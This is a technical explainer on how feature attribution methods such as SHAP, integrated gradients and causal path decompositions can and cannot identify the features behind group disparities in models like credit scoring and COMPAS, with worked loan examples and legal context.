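# How reliably feature attribution finds the features behind group disparities

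## Group disparities and feature attributions: the background

Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among its input features. If a lender's model gives an applicant a credit score of 1.7, a feature attribution might assign 1.2 of it to income and 0.5 to years of employment. A group disparity, or gap, is a difference between groups of people in a model's average score, decision rate or error rate. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race, is the protected attribute, whether or not the model receives it as an input. Auditors and developers apply feature attribution to group disparities when they want to know which features make a model treat groups differently and what they would have to change to narrow the gap.

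Regulators already trace group disparities to individual variables. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest over the risk that its AI underwriting models disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest used variables that led to disparate outcomes, including the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan default at an applicant's college. Earnest agreed to stop using it, according to the office. The law firm Hudson Cook notes that the office objected to Earnest's failure to test the variable's effect on Black and Hispanic applicants, not to the use of public default data as such. A lender in that position needs to identify the inputs that widen its group disparities before a regulator does.

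The people a model scores also have an interest in knowing where a disparity comes from, but they have less access to the model. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. It pointed out that the vendor did not disclose its calculations, so neither defendants nor the public could trace the source of the racial disparity in the scores. Outside auditors often examine a model that is already in use and that they cannot retrain. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi et al., 2025) argues that, for them, an audit is a way to understand the model's effects and inform later improvements. Developers can change the model, but they have to know where to start. Withholding the protected attribute from the model does not guarantee that the disparity disappears, because other features can carry information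 about that attribute and act as proxies for it.

### What fairness metrics measure

A fairness metric condenses a model's treatment of two groups into one or two numbers. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, such as granting a loan, and Y = 1 for the true outcome that would justify it, such as repayment. Demographic parity holds when both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

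P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

The demographic parity difference is the left side minus the right. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that this criterion rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups really do repay at different rates. They proposed two criteria that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

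P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal true positive rates (Y = 1) and equal false positive rates (Y = 0).

Fairness researchers test their methods most often on two public datasets, Adult and COMPAS. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, counted Adult in 118 articles and COMPAS in 81. Adult holds 48,842 records from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, with 14 attributes, including sex, race, age and education. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica assembled the COMPAS dataset for its audit of the COMPAS tool. It covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014, and links each defendant's demographics, criminal record and risk score to a record of any new offence that led to a jail booking within two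 years.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reports enough counts to calculate all three criteria. Here, the favourable decision is a "low risk" label, and the outcome that would justify it is not reoffending.

| Share with a "low risk" label | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants (demographic parity) | 41% | 65% |
| Those who did not reoffend (equal opportunity) | 55% | 77% |
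| Those who did reoffend (the added condition of equalised odds) | 28% | 48% |

COMPAS fails all three, but it comes much closer on a different test. Of the defendants it labelled higher-risk, 63% of the black and 59% of the white ones reoffended. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, restate a known impossibility result that applies beyond COMPAS: demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration (a given score meaning the same risk in each group) cannot all hold when the true outcome is more common in one group than in the other. An auditor therefore has to choose which gap to explain before asking which features explain it.

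The gap also depends on how the dataset's makers recorded the true outcome. Adult sets the cut-off for high earners at $50,000, which in 1994 was the 76th percentile of income for the United States as a whole and the 89th for women, so few women in the dataset count as high earners. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the data with the original incomes and found that the size of the disparities varied substantially as they moved the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000. In COMPAS the recorded outcome is a new arrest, which Fabris and colleagues treat as an imperfect stand-in for a new offence because it also reflects where and whom the police arrest.

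### Scores and decisions

Most models produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold that turns it into a decision. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. When ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk, black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely to get that label as white defendants who did not. When it applied a threshold of 8 to the same scores, they were three times as likely.

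A small loan model makes the difference easy to see. Take a lender that scores applicants by the rule

score = 0.02 × income in thousands of dollars + 0.1 × years employed

Applicants in group A have an average income of 60 and 5 years of employment, and those in group B have 50 and 3. For simplicity, assume everyone matches their group's average. Group A then scores 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, group B scores 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3, and the gap in scores is 0.4. If the lender approves everyone above 1.5, all of group A gets a loan and nobody in group B does, so the demographic parity difference is 1, the largest possible. If the lender lowers the threshold to 1.2, everyone gets a loan and the difference falls to 0, even though the gap in scores is still 0.4.

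Two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates, because the share of members who meet the threshold can differ. Hardt and colleagues note that under a stronger condition, where the score is statistically independent of group membership given the true outcome, decisions at any threshold satisfy equalised odds.

### Why the metric does not identify the features

Hardt and colleagues call their criteria and demographic parity "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the true outcome and the protected attribute. With two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, eight probabilities specify that distribution, and none of them involves an input feature. Hardt and colleagues also prove that situations that call for different intuitive judgments of fairness can have the same joint distribution, and no oblivious test can then tell them apart.

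The loan example shows that different models can produce the same gap. Suppose the lender replaced its rule with 0.04 × income − 0.7, which does not use employment. Group A would still score 1.7 and group B 1.3. The rule 0.2 × years employed + 0.7, which does not use income, also produces these scores. Every oblivious metric takes the same value for all three models, whatever the threshold, but a developer who wanted to close the gap would have to look at income in the first replacement, employment in the second, and both in the original.

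A disparity metric can also be zero when features have opposing effects. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the attribution software of that name, trains a credit model on simulated data with two deliberate errors. The records understate women's job history, which makes women look riskier, and omit some of women's defaults, which makes them look safer. The errors offset each other, so the average scores of women and men do not measurably differ. But the model picks up the missing defaults through a purchase score for one brand, which is higher for women in the simulation, so a woman who does not shop there still looks riskier because of the job-history error and gets no offsetting benefit. An auditor of a real lender would not know where to look for such errors, as the simulation's designer did.

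### How attributions divide an output

Most attributions in this field come from two methods, both of which compare a prediction with a baseline. The baseline is a reference input, or set of inputs, that the analyst has to choose.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a model the features take the place of the players. Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S take their actual values. The Shapley value of feature i is

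φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The factorial term is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of adding features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods that estimate these values for model predictions.

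To calculate v(S), the analyst must decide how to handle the features outside S. A common choice is to fill them in from the baseline. Another is to average the model's output over people who match the individual on the features in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that the two choices agree only when the features are statistically independent, and income and years of employment are seldom independent.

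Suppose an applicant from group A has an income of 60 and 5 years of employment. The baseline is the average of group B, with an income of 50 and 3 years of employment, and its score is 1.3. Raising only income to the applicant's level brings the score to 1.5, as does raising only years employed, and raising both brings it to 1.7. Each feature adds 0.2 whether it is raised first or second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2.

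Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for neural networks, works with the model's gradients instead of with orderings. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. Taken only at the input of interest, it can mislead. Imagine an output that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature has moved the output from 0 to 1. IG avoids this by adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

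IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model and α marks the position along the line. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. In the loan example, the gradients never change, so income gets 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and employment gets 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

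Both methods satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

For the loan applicant, the attributions add up to the difference in output, since 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.7 − 1.3. Completeness assures an auditor that the attributions account for the whole difference, but it doesn't determine how to split it between features. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where IG and the Shapley calculation split it differently. Let the output be the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. IG gives all of the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one along the entire path. The Shapley calculation gives each feature one half because it averages over both orders of changing the features, and the output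 rises only when the last one is changed. Both splits satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on them, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to those outputs and uses the coefficients as the attribution. Lundberg and Lee showed that with LIME's usual settings, its attributions can violate completeness, which they call local accuracy.

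### From one person to the whole gap

The attributions described so far are local, meaning that each divides one individual's prediction among the features. A disparity is a property of groups, so analysts explain it either by combining many local attributions or by attributing the disparity itself to the features. An average of local attributions is not necessarily an attribution of the disparity.

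Suppose the two groups in the loan example are equal in size and the baseline is now the average of all applicants: an income of 55, 4 years of employment and a score of 1.5. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the mean, if the calculation treats the features as independent. Each applicant in group A therefore gets +0.1 for both income and employment, and each applicant in group B gets −0.1 for both. Averaged over all applicants, each feature gets zero, or 0.1 if the analyst drops the signs before averaging. Both sets of averages are arithmetically correct, but neither divides up the gap between the groups, which is 0.4. A global attribution of that gap assigns 0.2 to income and 0.2 to employment.

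In real models, a feature's role can also change from person to person. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that features which matter across a whole model may not matter for a given individual, and vice versa. To keep the individual detail for as long as possible, Papanikou and colleagues compute local attributions for the people in each group, aggregate them within the group and then compare the groups.

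*Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) separates the two kinds of total. If an analyst attributes the probability that the model gives to each person's correct label and averages the results over the dataset, the values add up to the model's expected accuracy minus a constant. A feature with a high value there helps the model predict well but may have little to do with any disparity. The paper therefore redefines v(S) so that the values add up to the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. This total is a gap in scores, and it equals the gap in decisions only if the model decides at random with those probabilities, which a lender with a fixed threshold does not do. In the loan example, the 0.2 for income and the 0.2 for employment add up to the whole score gap, whether the lender approves half of the applicants or all of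 them.

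## Deciding what it means for a feature to drive a disparity

An auditor who reports that income drives a lender's approval gap could mean any of four things:

- The model uses income to calculate its scores.
- Income carries information about group membership that also shows up in the scores.
- Belonging to a group affects people's incomes and, through them, their scores.
- The gap would shrink if someone changed the applicants' incomes, or removed income from the data and retrained the model.

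Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false. Suppose the lender in the loan example adopts the income-only rule, 0.04 × income − 0.7. Everyone still matches their group's average income and employment, so either feature reveals an applicant's group. Suppose also that group A is married and group B is single, and that their differences in income and employment come entirely from age. Older people are more likely to be married and have had longer to build a career. Marriage itself then has no effect on the scores.

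| | Income | Years employed |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses it | Yes | No |
| It carries group information that also shows up in the scores | Yes | Yes |
| Group membership affects the scores through it | No | No |
| The gap closes if group B gets group A's values | Yes | No |
| The gap closes if the lender removes it and retrains | No | No |

In the last row, the gap stays at 0.4 because the features are redundant. A model retrained without income can produce exactly the same scores with the rule 0.2 × years employed + 0.7.

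### Marginal and conditional treatment of absent features

The two ways of filling in the features outside S when calculating v(S) for a Shapley value are marginal treatment, which ignores the individual's other features, and conditional treatment, which uses only people who match the individual on the features in S. If x is the individual and X is a random person from the data, the two definitions are

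marginal: v(S) = E[F(x on S, X elsewhere)]

conditional: v(S) = E[F(X) | X = x on S]

The choice can move credit between a protected attribute and its proxies. For an applicant from group A, with two groups of equal size and the average score of 1.5 as the baseline, there is 0.2 to divide. Group membership counts as a feature here, even if the model does not receive it. Under the income-only rule, marginal treatment gives all 0.2 to income. Under conditional treatment, any one of the three features reveals the group and therefore the score, so whichever comes first in an order gets the full 0.2. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets about 0.067 on average.

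Now compare a rule that ignores income and simply gives 1.7 to group A and 1.3 to group B.

| | Income | Years employed | Group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income-only rule, marginal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Group-only rule, marginal | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Either rule, conditional | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Marginal values show which input each rule uses. Conditional values are the same for both rules because the rules give every actual applicant the same score. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show more generally that if the other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace sex in the model with a formula that calculates it from them. The marginal value for sex then falls to zero, but the predictions, any bias in them and the conditional values stay the same. On census data, Frye and colleagues fine-tuned a network until its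 marginal value for sex was zero, and it still agreed with the original on 98.5% of the records.

Conditional treatment has the opposite weakness and can assign importance to a feature the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a substantial conditional value because it correlates with the inputs. The same property could expose a model's dependence, through correlated inputs, on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out, although Chen and colleagues add that a correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

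They then tested whether marginal or conditional Shapley values would be more useful to a loan applicant. They trained a default-risk model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40. They conclude that marginal values suit questions about a particular model and conditional values suit questions about the world that produced the data.

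Marginal treatment can also combine features that no real person has together, such as "never married" and "husband". A model's output for such a combination may be meaningless. Frye and colleagues built an artificial outlier-detection task in which only the first five of 20 features made a record unusual. Even for a detector with perfect accuracy, marginal attributions failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Conditional attributions made far fewer errors, but they require estimating how all the features depend on each other, which is hard when there are many features.

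Frye and colleagues found some evidence that conditional values agree with the results of retraining. They trained a separate random forest on every subset of ten yes-or-no features, 1,024 forests in all, and calculated each feature's average gain in accuracy. These averages agreed with the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten features. However, they measure accuracy rather than disparity, and a feature's average over subsets can differ from the effect of removing it from the full set. In the loan example, income has a positive conditional value, yet removing it changes nothing because years of employment takes its place.

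### Asymmetric Shapley values

Neither treatment accounts for which features cause which. Even marginal values, which some researchers call "interventional", involve changing the model's inputs, not people's actual circumstances. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which analysts rarely state.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, bring in causal knowledge through the order of the features. An ordinary Shapley value gives every order the same weight. An asymmetric Shapley value lets the analyst choose a weight w(π) for each order π, as long as the weights add up to 1:

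φᵢ = Σ w(π) × (v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i))

The values still satisfy completeness, but features with identical information can now receive unequal shares. An analyst looking for root causes uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects. Suppose the groups in the loan example are men and women, and sex affects both income and employment. With conditional treatment, which Frye, Rowat and Feige use throughout, sex gets the full 0.2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes last.

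They applied the root-cause version to a model trained on the Adult data, placing age, sex, native country and race before features such as marital status, occupation and hours worked. Sex had a fairly small ordinary value but the largest asymmetric one, equivalent to about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex already provided much of the information that the model gained from the later features.

Reversing the order gives a test for unresolved discrimination, meaning influence of a protected attribute that does not pass through a variable the analyst considers legitimate. In college admissions, for example, men and women may apply to different departments, some more competitive than others. If the analyst considers department choice legitimate, they place department before gender in every order. The value for gender then measures what gender adds once department is known.

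Frye, Rowat and Feige tried this on two synthetic datasets. In one, the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because more women applied to the competitive department. In the other, men at the university also referred other men, the data did not record these referrals, and the rates were 64% and 36%. The demographic parity differences were similar, at 24 and 28 points, although the processes were different. The asymmetric value for gender was zero in the first dataset and clearly positive in the second.

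The result depends on the analyst's judgement about which channels are legitimate. If a department had discouraged women from applying, treating department choice as legitimate would hide that. The test can also miss direct use of the protected attribute. If the analyst accepts income as a legitimate channel in the loan example, group membership gets a value of zero even under the group-only rule, because income reveals the group. Real features seldom reveal the group so completely, but the better they predict it, the less the test can detect.

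### Dividing the gap among causal paths

An asymmetric value combines all the routes by which a feature affects the output. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) presents FACTS, a method that instead divides the gap among the individual routes. FACTS needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

FACTS first finds every path that can carry a statistical association between the protected attribute and the prediction. These include paths through a common cause, such as marital status ← age → income → score. FACTS leaves out paths where two arrows point into the same variable, such as sex → income ← talent → score, because sex and talent can both affect income without being related to each other.

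FACTS then computes Shapley values for the paths instead of the features. For each set of paths, it recomputes a person's features with regression models, using the person's actual group along the paths in the set and a randomly drawn group along the rest. A path's value for that person is the average change in the prediction when the path is added to the set. The difference between the groups' average values is the path's contribution to the gap. In theory, the contributions add up to the demographic parity difference, even when the model's output is a yes-or-no decision.

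Pan and colleagues applied FACTS to a model that predicts 15-year survival from health-survey data on 14,704 people, and compared its predictions for white and non-white people. Economic status, which covers a poverty index and eligibility for food programmes, had an ordinary Shapley contribution of 0.0318 to the gap and an asymmetric one of 0.0355. FACTS divided the 0.0355 into 0.0324 that reached the prediction directly and 0.0031 that passed through the sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. Blood cell counts contributed −0.0082, so they narrowed the gap.

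With estimated regressions, the contributions add up to the gap only approximately. For a neural network, the total was off by 7% of the gap on Adult and 6% on COMPAS. An older method that follows only paths leading outwards from the protected attribute was off by 23% and 59%. Even a total close to the gap can be divided wrongly among the paths. Pan and colleagues could check the individual path contributions only on synthetic data, where FACTS had errors of 6% to 10% and the older method 7% to 20%. Nobody knows the true causal graphs for the real datasets. They took the graphs for Adult and the health survey from earlier studies, and for COMPAS they inferred one with an algorithm and corrected some of the arrows using domain knowledge.

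A simpler causal split separates the direct effect of group membership from the effect that passes through other features. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applied this split to 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State, where lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white ones. The estimated effect of race was 7.9 percentage points, of which 1.9 were direct and 6.1 passed through debt, income, loan size relative to property value, and credit score. SHAP, applied to a model trained on the same decisions, attributed only 0.8 points to race.

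The difference between 0.8 and 1.9 is weak evidence for Rajamanickam's claim that SHAP failed. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect, 0.1 to 3.6, includes 0.8. The public data also lack credit scores, and Rajamanickam inferred them partly from lenders' reasons for denials, which makes a supposed cause of the decision depend on the decision. Rajamanickam argues that the split is valid even if unmeasured factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both finances and denials. But the proof assumes that the denial rate observed at a given level of finances equals the rate that would result from setting everyone's finances to that level, and these can differ when such factors exist. The study illustrates how a causal question differs from a question about a model's inputs, but its exact percentages are uncertain.

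### Potential contributions

*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) proposes a measure for cases where an outsider can see the features and decisions but not the model, or where a human made the final decision. It defines the disparity as the mutual information between the protected attribute and the decision, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about a person's group that the decision removes. With two groups of equal size, the disparity is 0 if the decision reveals nothing about the group and 1 if it reveals the group completely.

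A feature's potential contribution is the average increase in redundant information when the feature is added to a set of features, with the usual Shapley weights. Redundant information is information about the group that is present both in the decision and in the set of features. Dutta and colleagues contrast this measure with an interventional contribution, which requires access to the model because the analyst holds the absent features constant and recalculates the disparity.

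They compare the two in three thought experiments about college admissions. Z is the applicant's group and U is the applicant's ability. Z and U are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table gives the contributions of the first and second features, in bits.

| First feature | Second feature | Decision or score | Disparity | Interventional | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
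| Z + U | Z + U | First feature | 1/2 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Z + U | U | First minus second | 1 | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/4 and 1/4 |
| Z | U | 1 if exactly one feature is 1 | 0 | 1/2 and −1/2 | 0 and 0 |

In the top row, the features are scores in two courses. The scores always match, and the college uses only the first. The interventional contributions correctly describe this rule. But if the admissions committee responds by dropping the first course and retraining, the disparity can return through the second. The potential contributions divide the half bit equally between the two courses, which indicates this risk.

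The middle row shows why checking features one at a time is not enough. Ability is unrelated to the group, but subtracting it from the first score leaves exactly Z. The two features form what *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls a complex proxy, a set of features jointly linked to the protected attribute, whereas a simple proxy is a single feature.

In the bottom row, the college admits high-ability applicants from one group and low-ability applicants from the other. Both groups have the same admission rate, so there is no overall disparity and all the potential contributions are zero. The interventional contributions show that the second feature masks a disparity that the first would create on its own.

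Dutta and colleagues use the word "potential" because the measure cannot establish that changing a feature would change the disparity. Unlike model-based attributions, the measure can detect information about the group that is in the decisions but not in the recorded features. If the potential contributions add up to less than the disparity, the decisions contain such information, perhaps because an admissions officer took the applicant's group into account. Mutual information does not show which group is worse off, so that requires a separate comparison of decision rates.

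### When equal shares hide an interaction

An attribution can correctly describe how a model uses its features and still be a poor guide to changing the gap. The lender's original rule uses both income and years employed. If the lender approves only scores above 1.6, group A gets loans and group B does not, so the demographic parity difference is 1. The table shows the results of giving group B one or both of group A's values, at this cutoff and at 1.4 for comparison.

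| Values given to group B | Score | Cutoff 1.6 | Cutoff 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | Refused | Refused |
| Group A's income | 1.5 | Refused | Approved |
| Group A's years employed | 1.5 | Refused | Approved |
| Both | 1.7 | Approved | Approved |

At a cutoff of 1.6, neither change alone is enough for approval, so whichever feature changes second gets the full credit of 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so its Shapley share is one half. At a cutoff of 1.4, either change alone is enough, so the feature that changes first gets the full credit, and the shares are again one half each.

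Equalising income closes none of the gap at 1.6 and all of it at 1.4, but a developer who saw only the shares might expect it to close half. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs the values v(S) for the individual sets of features, which are lost when the Shapley calculation averages them.

### Matching the question to the purpose

An audit of a model in use should first check whether the model uses a feature, and marginal values are suited to that. A marginal value of zero for the protected attribute does not rule out proxies, so the auditor also needs to examine which features, alone or together, carry information about that attribute. Conditional values or potential contributions can help with this.

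The answer to which features drive a disparity applies to one trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of a credit model in which zip code, a proxy for race, is strongly correlated with income bracket. If the two are about equally important, retraining with a different random seed could move zip code from third place in a SHAP ranking to eighth, and an audit of a single model has a roughly even chance of flagging it. The paper recommends combining attributions from several trained models. This gives a more stable picture of a lender's training procedure, but an audit of how applicants are treated has to examine the one model that the lender deployed.

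The question a legal claim raises depends on the law. In the United States, disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact is the discriminatory effect of a practice that is neutral on its face. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, amending the regulation that implements the act. The rule the removed provisions that supported disparate-impact liability under the act, effective July 21, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and state law, and that neutral criteria adopted as proxies for protected characteristics still count as intentional discrimination under the credit act. Two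 organisations challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them.

A disparate-impact claim therefore needs evidence that a practice produces a gap, and often that an alternative would serve the lender's purpose with a smaller gap. The effect of changing or removing a feature is central to both. For a claim that a lender intentionally adopted a proxy, attributions can help to show that the model uses the feature, and an analysis of the data can show that the feature contains information about group membership, but neither shows why the lender chose it. Rajamanickam equates direct effects with disparate treatment and indirect effects with disparate impact. An intentional proxy does not fit this scheme, because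 race affects the decision indirectly, through the proxy, but the law still treats the discrimination as intentional.

To repair a disparity, the lender needs to know how a change would affect the gap. If the lender plans to keep the model and help applicants raise their scores, marginal values can suggest which features to try first, as they did in the LendingClub experiment. If it plans to remove a feature, it has to retrain the model without that feature and measure the gap again, because another feature may drive the gap instead. Where features interact, as they do at the cutoff of 1.6, the lender also has to test changes in combination.

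## Attributing the disparity itself across a whole dataset

Once an auditor has settled what "drives" should mean, they can divide the gap between groups among the features, so that the shares add up to that gap instead of to one person's score. Different methods can give different shares for the same model, partly because some divide a gap in scores, some divide a gap in decisions, and one divides the variation in decisions within each group.

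### Group differences of SHAP values

The simplest method comes from Scott Lundberg, co-creator of SHAP. The analyst computes SHAP values for everyone against the same baseline, averages each feature's values within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. In the loan example, with the average of all applicants as the baseline, the result is:

| | Income | Years employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
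| Average SHAP value in group A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average SHAP value in group B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The differences add up to the gap because of completeness. For every person x,

F(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + … + φₙ(x)

where φ₀, the average output over the baseline, is the same for everyone. Subtracting group B's average from group A's removes φ₀ and leaves

average F in A − average F in B = Σ (average φᵢ in A − average φᵢ in B)

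SHAP's fairness tutorial breaks down the gap between women's and men's predicted default risk by feature, using 10,000 simulated loan applicants. Women and men have the same true risk of default, so any gap must come from errors that the simulation adds. When the records understate women's income, the model rates women as riskier, and the decomposition attributes the gap to reported income. When the records omit some of women's late payments, the model rates women as safer, and the decomposition attributes the gap to late payments.

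Errors in the recorded outcomes are harder to locate. If the records omit some of women's defaults, no gap appears at first, because none of the model's four features correlates with sex. Adding the brand purchase score, which is higher for women, produces a gap that the decomposition attributes to that score, even though the score is accurate and the error is in the outcomes. To detect this, the tutorial adds sex to the model for diagnosis only. The brand score's contribution then moves to sex, while a misrecorded job history keeps its contribution. The two cases separate this clearly because the simulated brand score is just a noisy record of sex. A real proxy, such as marital status, may also predict default in its own right and would then probably keep part of its contribution.

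Even with that test, the decomposition cannot distinguish a recording error from a real difference. Reported income would get the same kind of share whether the women in the data really earned less or the records understated their income. A lender could fix a recording error by correcting the records, but not a real difference in income.

The shares also depend on the scale of the output. The tutorial's attributions are for log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a predicted probability p. A rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75. A feature's share of a gap in log-odds can therefore differ from its share of a gap in probabilities or approval rates.

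### Fairness Shapley values

Begley and colleagues reach a similar decomposition from the other direction. Instead of explaining each prediction and then comparing groups, they build the comparison into the value function. Let f(x) be the predicted probability of a favourable outcome, and let p(A) and p(B) be the groups' shares of the population. Each person's output becomes

g(x) = f(x)/p(A) for a member of group A

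g(x) = −f(x)/p(B) for a member of group B

The value of a feature set S is the expected value of g under marginal treatment, where the features outside S come from a random person in the data. The sign and the divisor depend on the person's real group, even when the calculation replaces their recorded sex or race. A feature's fairness Shapley value, Φᵢ, is the average of its Shapley values over everyone.

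To see what these values add up to, start with one person. By completeness, their Shapley values add up to g(x) minus the value of the empty set. Averaged over the population, g(x) gives

p(A) × (average f in A)/p(A) − p(B) × (average f in B)/p(B) = average f in A − average f in B

For the empty set, every feature comes from a random person, so f takes its overall average in both groups. The same calculation then gives the overall average minus itself, which is zero. This leaves the sum rule

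Σ Φᵢ = average f in A − average f in B

In the loan example, each group is half the population, so g doubles each score and reverses the sign for group B. The income attribution is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for everyone in group A and −2 × (−0.1) = 0.2 for everyone in group B, so the average is again 0.2.

The result matches Lundberg's because multiplying an output by a constant multiplies its Shapley values by the same constant, so Φᵢ is always the difference between the groups' average Shapley values for feature i. The two methods give identical shares if they explain the same output and treat absent features the same way. In practice, Begley and colleagues explain probabilities, whereas the tutorial explains log-odds.

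The same calculation can be adapted to other fairness criteria. For equal opportunity, the analyst repeats it using only people whose true outcome is favourable, and the values add up to the gap in expected true positive rates. Conditional demographic parity compares only people who match on variables the analyst considers legitimate, so the analyst runs the calculation within each set of matching people.

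### What happens when a model stops using sex

Begley and colleagues tested fairness Shapley values on the Adult dataset. They trained a neural network to predict high income, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in its output when a person's recorded sex changed. This removed the network's direct dependence on sex, and the fairness Shapley value for sex fell to zero. But the demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the network made the same prediction as before for more than 98% of the test records. The fairness Shapley values rose for marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife), which are both proxies for sex.

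As in the similar experiment by Frye and colleagues, an attribution of zero for sex does not rule out a disparity that arises through proxies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) identifies an exception for linear models whose features are statistically independent of each other. For these models, the protected attribute's Shapley values are all zero exactly when the output is independent of group membership. This equivalence fails when the features depend on each other, as sex and marital status do in the Adult dataset.

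Begley and colleagues argue that their values resist manipulation because a developer cannot reduce their sum without reducing the disparity. That is true of the sum, but the sum equals the disparity, which an auditor can measure without attributions. The attributions add only each feature's share, and the experiment shows that a developer can move those shares from one feature to another while giving up little. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that shares by feature also ignore causal relations between features, which FACTS takes into account.

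Comparing how much a feature contributes to the gap and to accuracy can help a developer decide whether to keep it. In the original network, marital status contributed the most to accuracy and was also a major contributor to the gap.

Begley and colleagues also used their Shapley values to examine a model corrected to reduce the gap. They froze the original network and trained a second one to supply a correction that, when added to the original, made the gap small. Shapley values are additive, so the attributions for the original and the correction sum to those for the corrected model. In that model, the contributions of marital status and several other features almost exactly offset those of sex and relationship, so the gap was close to zero even though the model still used sex directly.

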